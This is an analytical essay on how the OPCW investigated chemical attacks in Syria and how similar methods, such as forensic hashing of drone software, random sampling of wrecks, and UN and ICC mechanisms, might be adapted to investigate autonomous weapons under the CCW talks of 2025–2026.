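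The most serious dispute was over Douma, where the team's third report blamed a Syrian helicopter for dropping two chlorine cylinders and killing 43 people in April 2018. In 2019 somebody leaked an assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW inspector, who thought the cylinders were more likely to have been placed by hand. Russia and Syria cited it as proof that the OPCW had suppressed evidence. The OPCW replied that Henderson had not belonged to the Fact-Finding Mission and had worked with incomplete information. The team later had other experts examine the damage, and their findings supported a drop from the air. Those findings answer Henderson's assessment better than the comment on his role does, because they address the physical evidence.

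Syria also argued that a chemical attack on an open valley like the one at Kafr Zeita would have been militarily pointless, but opposition groups had command posts in the caves there. Chlorine is about 2.5 times as heavy as air and sinks into low places, and the cylinder landed beside two ventilation openings. Witnesses described the evening as calm, so the gas would have lingered.

The political consequences of the team's findings came slowly. After the first report, Western states pressed the OPCW's Executive Council to condemn Syria, according to Space War's *Western powers seek condemnation of Syria over sarin attacks* (2020). In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining chemical weapons. Syria did not comply, and in April 2021 the member states suspended its voting rights. Assad's government still did not let the investigators in, even after the team's first four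 reports. The member states restored Syria's voting rights in July 2026, citing a "significant change in circumstances". By September the new authorities had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such work since 2014, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026).

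## Who could investigate the use of autonomous weapons, and under what rules?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons in all circumstances, so when the OPCW's investigators showed that a helicopter had dropped chlorine on Kafr Zeita, they also showed that the attack was illegal. An investigator who shows that software chose a drone's target has no comparable rule to apply. Governments have discussed creating one since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons, such as blinding lasers, through separate protocols that bind only the states that join them.

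### The treaty talks after November 2026

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without an agreement to negotiate a binding protocol. It gave the Geneva experts until 2028 to draft an instrument by consensus and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). The experts will meet for ten days a year, starting on 1 March 2027.

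The United States had asked for a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that such a document would be easier to update and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Austria, Brazil, Mexico and four other countries wanted a draft protocol by November 2027. Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that nearly 100 countries spoke in favour of negotiating a binding ban, and quotes the Swiss foreign ministry calling the outcome "a significant step forward". The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate.

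The new mandate goes further than the old one, which only required the experts to agree on possible elements of an instrument. But a single country can still block the result. In the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee, where a majority is enough, 163 states voted in October to call for negotiations on an instrument. The United States, Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus voted against.

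### What the draft text requires

The conference endorsed the elements that the experts had adopted in September as the starting point for the new instrument. According to 日本時事新聞's summary, states should operate autonomous weapons under responsible human command and control. They should also suitably limit the scale, duration and area of an operation and the types of target, and be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible. Human Rights Watch considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiations, although it does not fully reflect the progress made in the talks (*UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing*, 2026).

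The experts had provisionally agreed on somewhat stronger wording in their December draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). That draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and prohibited using autonomous weapons whose effects the users could not anticipate and limit as the laws of war require. The ICRC complained that the September text contains no ban on unpredictable weapons, despite wide support for one.

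The September text refers to "control and human judgment". Greece preferred the earlier word order but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control, according to a United Nations transcript. In another United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record that the phrase creates no new legal standard and does not require constant, direct human control. Russia told a preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, that each state should decide for itself what form control takes. If each state did so, an outside investigator could establish exactly what an operator saw and did but have no common standard for judging it.

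The September definition covers any system that "is capable of" selecting and attacking a target by itself, but excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out an attack choose the specific target and the timing. A drone with both a piloted and an autonomous mode could therefore fall outside the definition when a pilot makes those choices. Anyone applying a rule based on this definition would have to find out how the target was chosen in each attack.

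A clause in the December draft also said states "must ensure effective internal mechanisms" for investigating and reporting incidents with autonomous weapons that may involve violations of the laws of war. This would only require each army to investigate itself. The clause may not have survived. Austria complained at the preparatory meeting that the experts had deleted important paragraphs and that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute, and the summary in 日本時事新聞 mentions no duty to investigate.

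The CCW has no inspectors who could investigate instead. The November conference added one permanent post to the small unit that supports the treaty, whereas the OPCW employs about 500 people.

### What a finding of autonomy changes in law

Without a ban on autonomous weapons, an attack is not unlawful merely because software selected the target. The laws of war require attackers to aim only at military objectives, to refrain if they expect excessive harm to civilians, and to take feasible precautions. A drone that finds and destroys an army truck on an empty road may satisfy all these rules. The drone pilots who chased civilians around Kherson broke them, even though they selected every target themselves.

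A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, so it cannot escape responsibility by showing that software picked the target. But whether a human or software picked it may change which rule the state broke. If a drone pilot recognised a bus and attacked it anyway, the state violated the ban on attacking civilians. If the drone's software mistook the bus for an army truck, lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake violates that ban. It would be easier to argue that the army failed to take precautions, for instance because it released a drone with a poor recognition model over a road that buses use. To prove this, investigators would need the army's test results and its instructions to crews more than a log of the last few seconds before the strike.

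The mode of control matters most for criminal liability, because guilt depends on what a person knew and intended. If software chose the bus, prosecutors have to look at whoever released the drone. Sending it over a bus route with "bus" among its target classes would be good evidence of intent. If the only class was "military truck", the commander may have been careless without meaning to hit civilians. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) generally requires that the accused meant to cause the result or knew that it would follow in the ordinary course of events. The ICC might therefore acquit a careless commander whom the tribunal might have convicted.

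Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish crimes by their subordinates. This rule is hard to apply to software, because a drone cannot commit a crime, and if nobody in the unit committed one, the commander had nothing to prevent or punish. A record of earlier mistakes would be more damaging to the commander. If the same software had already hit two buses and the commander had read the reports, the commander would find it much harder to claim not to have expected a third. Investigators should therefore note the software version in every drone they examine, even when the strike seems unimportant.

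States must already investigate war crimes that their own forces may have committed. But an army that attributes a wrong target to a software error may conclude that nobody committed a crime and end the investigation. The December clause would have covered such cases, because it applied to "incidents" that might involve a violation, whether or not anyone was criminally liable. If an army finds that software chose the wrong target, it should then question the people who set the target classes, tested the model and approved its use. It should also preserve that version of the software before an update replaces it.

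### Which parts of the chemical model carry over

Several of the OPCW's procedures would work for drones with little change. Investigators could seal a drone's computer as the OPCW seals a sample. They could also copy its disk, use a hash to show that each copy is exact, and let any number of laboratories examine the copies. This would give them an advantage over chemists, who use up some of the material in every test.

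The OPCW relies on designated laboratories that must pass regular proficiency tests. A body for autonomous weapons could test laboratories by sending them wrecks from trial flights, some piloted and some not, and counting how often they correctly identified which were piloted. It could also interview witnesses, as the OPCW does, although the most useful witnesses would be the launch crew rather than the people who were attacked.

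The separation of use from attribution is also worth keeping, but with autonomous weapons, use would be the harder question. In Syria, the Fact-Finding Mission could often establish that somebody had used chlorine or sarin, but it was harder to establish who. After a drone strike, everybody may know which army launched the drone but not whether the attack involved an autonomous weapon as the treaty defines it.

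The main difference from chemical weapons investigations is that there is no chemical trace to find. Sarin leaves breakdown products in soil and blood, and chlorine changed the colour of a brass valve in Kafr Zeita. The act that the treaty prohibits produces these traces itself, and attackers cannot easily prevent them. A drone strike looks the same at the point of impact whether software or a human selected the target. The software's decision leaves a record only if engineers built the drone to keep one, and the explosion may destroy that record.

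This contrast holds even for chlorine, an ordinary industrial chemical that, like a Jetson, becomes part of a weapon only when somebody uses it that way. The investigators in Kafr Zeita could infer the chlorine's purpose from physical facts, because dropping a cylinder of it on a village from a helicopter has no industrial use. A Jetson in a crashed attack drone does not allow the same inference, because it could have been there for navigation or terminal guidance.

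Three other things the OPCW depends on are missing. One is an agreed definition of what the treaty prohibits. The September text has one, but governments still interpret it differently. EJIL: Talk! points out that the experts dropped an earlier requirement that the parts of an autonomous weapon be "functionally integrated". A distant sensor, or a server that processes its data, could therefore count as part of the weapon system just because it might help select a target. This reading could help investigators, because a right to inspect the weapon would then extend to the computers that support it, but armies would presumably resist it for the same reason.

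Investigators also lack reference samples. The OPCW keeps a database of the measurements that known chemical agents produce, so a laboratory can check an unknown sample against it. Nobody has a similar collection of military drone software, and one would soon be out of date, since crews may receive a new version every few weeks.

Armies also have not declared which autonomous weapons they possess. After Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, the OPCW took samples from its declared stocks. In 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism found an unusual impurity both in a sarin ingredient from those stocks and in samples from Khan Sheikhoun, which helped to connect the attack to the Syrian government. States could allow similar comparisons for drones by depositing a hash of every software version they issue. Investigators could then match a file from a wreck to a declared version without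 anyone publishing the code. An army could cheat by not depositing a version, but finding an undeclared version in a wreck would be suspicious.

### Proposals for checking after use

Kallenborn argues for investigating weapons after use because their autonomy is mostly in the code. Inspectors who visited a depot could count drones, but a crew might switch on the autonomous mode the next day. A drone that comes down in battle shows what an army sent. If investigators found a violation, other states could impose sanctions, which might deter the next one. This is a good reason to examine weapons after use, but an army whose drones have an ordinary computer and several possible modes could expect most investigations to end without a finding.

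Gubrud and Altmann's tamper-proof records would put the burden of proof on the army that launched the weapon. Hashes could make this acceptable to armies that want to keep their records secret. After each engagement, the army would store the video, the operator's commands and the weapon's log in one file, and send only the file's hash to an international body. If inspectors later asked about a strike, the army would have to produce a file that matched the hash, so it could not rewrite the file after learning that the weapon had killed civilians.

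Such a system would work best if investigators also examined wreckage. A drone for which no army had registered a hash would be evidence of a violation even if its memory had burnt. The main problem is persuading armies to join, because those most likely to use autonomous weapons illegally would have the least reason to keep the records.

Neither idea depends on a large organisation like the OPCW. The UN Secretary-General already has a mechanism for investigating the alleged use of chemical and biological weapons, which could serve as a model although nobody designed it for drones. Its main features are simple:

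- **Mandate:** establish whether somebody used such a weapon, without naming the perpetrator.
- **Trigger:** a report from any UN member state, after which the Secretary-General decides whether to investigate.
- **Access:** with the consent of the state where the incident happened.
- **Staff:** experts and laboratories that governments have nominated in advance.

In August 2013 a team working under this mechanism was already in Damascus when rockets hit the suburb of Ghouta. The team reached the area five days later and found clear and convincing evidence of sarin. The Security Council did not have to vote to send it. A similar mission for autonomous weapons would need specialists in bomb disposal, data recovery, machine learning and military radio who were ready to leave within days. A country under attack usually wants the wreckage examined, so the requirement of consent would be less of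 an obstacle than it sounds.

### Objections and possible answers

Armies will not want foreigners reading the software of their best weapons, and a state that holds an enemy's drone may be almost as secretive about what it has learned from it. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with a similar problem through managed access, which lets a state cover sensitive equipment during an inspection as long as it finds another way to answer the inspectors' questions. Inspectors could test a drone's behavior without seeing its code. They could place its computer in a closed room, feed it video of trucks and buses, and record whether it orders a dive when nobody has marked a target. A hash taken when the wreck was recovered would be enough to confirm that they were testing the same version of the software.

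Selective access is a harder problem. Ukraine can offer outside investigators many Russian drones but has little reason to offer its own, and the reverse is true of Russia. A body that examined only what one side provided could reach accurate findings about every wreck and still give a misleading picture of the war. It should at least ask both sides for the same things and publish a list of what each refused to provide.

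Investigators may sometimes draw conclusions from a refusal to share evidence. In 1946 two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, where Britain could not freely collect evidence. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice decided that when another state controls the territory, the injured state can rely more freely on circumstantial evidence, provided its inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. By analogy, an army that withholds its ground station records should not benefit from their absence. But a refusal alone would not show that the records are incriminating, since armies keep almost all such records secret.

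A veto can stop any body that depends on the Security Council, as happened to the panel on North Korea. The OPCW's members avoided this by majority vote, but the CCW works by consensus, so its members could not. The General Assembly could, and in December 2016 it voted by 105 to 15 to set up the UN body that now prepares case files on Syria. The 163 votes in October suggest there might be a majority for something similar, although it is easier to vote for talks than for inspections. The Assembly could not force Russia, the United States or any other state to admit inspectors.

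The OPCW's team spent nearly two years on one cylinder, and the armies in Ukraine use thousands of small drones a day, so no organisation could investigate every strike. It would not need to if it took samples. Suppose investigators examined 100 drones chosen at random from those that came down in one sector. If 5% of all the drones there selected their own targets, the chance of finding none among the 100 would be 0.95 to the power of 100, or about 0.6%. Finding none would therefore make the investigators fairly confident that the true share was below 5%. With the usual 95% confidence, they could put the upper limit at about 3%.

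That calculation assumes that the examiners can always recognise a drone that selected its own target. If they missed half of these drones because of burnt memory and missing logs, the upper limit would double to about 6%. The sample also has to be random. Investigators could decide in advance to examine every tenth drone that fell in the sector, so that nobody could choose which ones they received. They would still have to correct for jamming, which brings down some kinds of drone more often than others.

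A sample would not establish who chose the target in a particular strike, so it could not support a conviction. This would matter less under a treaty that banned all autonomous attacks. If investigators knew that some of the 100 drones launched at a town had selected their own targets, they could conclude that the army had broken the treaty without knowing which drones had done so. Investigating patterns would therefore work better for enforcing a rule on states than a rule on individual crews.

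### The bodies that already exist

Until governments set up something new, four kinds of existing body could take on such cases:

| Body | Who can start an inquiry | What it decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions panel | Security Council | Whether somebody broke an embargo or other sanctions | A veto can prevent or end it |
| Human Rights Council commission | Majority of the Council's members voting | Whether the parties violated human rights or the laws of war | It cannot compel anyone to give evidence |
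| International Criminal Court | Its prosecutor, a member state or the Security Council | Whether a particular person is guilty of a crime | Limited jurisdiction, and no police of its own |
| National prosecutors | The prosecutors themselves | Whether a particular person is guilty of a crime | They often work for one of the warring states |

A sanctions panel is the least suitable investigator, because an embargo violation does not depend on how the weapon was controlled. The Security Council could ask a panel to report on autonomous attacks as well, but a panel has about six members, and the Council would have to add people who can read a drone's memory.

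A Human Rights Council commission would be the best body to start with. No state has a veto in the Council, and "reasonable grounds" is a realistic standard for this kind of evidence. Around Kherson, the commission on Ukraine has already collected hundreds of videos and drawn conclusions from what an operator could see. To investigate drones without a pilot, a commission would need a forensic laboratory, which a neutral government could lend. It would still depend on cooperation, and the commission on Ukraine received none from Russia.

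The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions also created a permanent 15-member commission to investigate serious violations. It has existed since 1991 but carried out its first mission only in 2017, in eastern Ukraine. It can normally act only if the states concerned have accepted its role, and Russia withdrew its acceptance in 2019.

The ICC can try Russians for war crimes committed in Ukraine. But when Ukraine joined the court in 2025, it declared that for seven years it would not accept the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by its own nationals. The court's statute does not make using an autonomous weapon a crime in itself, so the prosecutor would have to prove an ordinary war crime, such as intentionally attacking civilians. In 2024 the judges issued arrest warrants for two Russian commanders over a campaign of missile strikes on Ukraine's power grid. That case concerns what the commanders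 ordered over several months. The prosecutor could take a similar approach to autonomous weapons by charging officers who kept launching a type of drone they knew was hitting civilians, without having to reconstruct the last seconds of each flight.

National prosecutors usually reach the wreckage first, and they can obtain phone records for a SIM card and question prisoners. Their findings would be more credible if they worked with countries outside the war, as Dutch, Australian, Belgian, Malaysian and Ukrainian investigators did after a missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014. Their evidence included much of the wreckage, which they took to the Netherlands, as well as intercepted calls, photographs of the launcher and witness accounts. In 2022, a Dutch court convicted three men in their absence for their part in bringing down the airliner. The investigators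 suspended their work the following year without identifying the crew that fired the missile.
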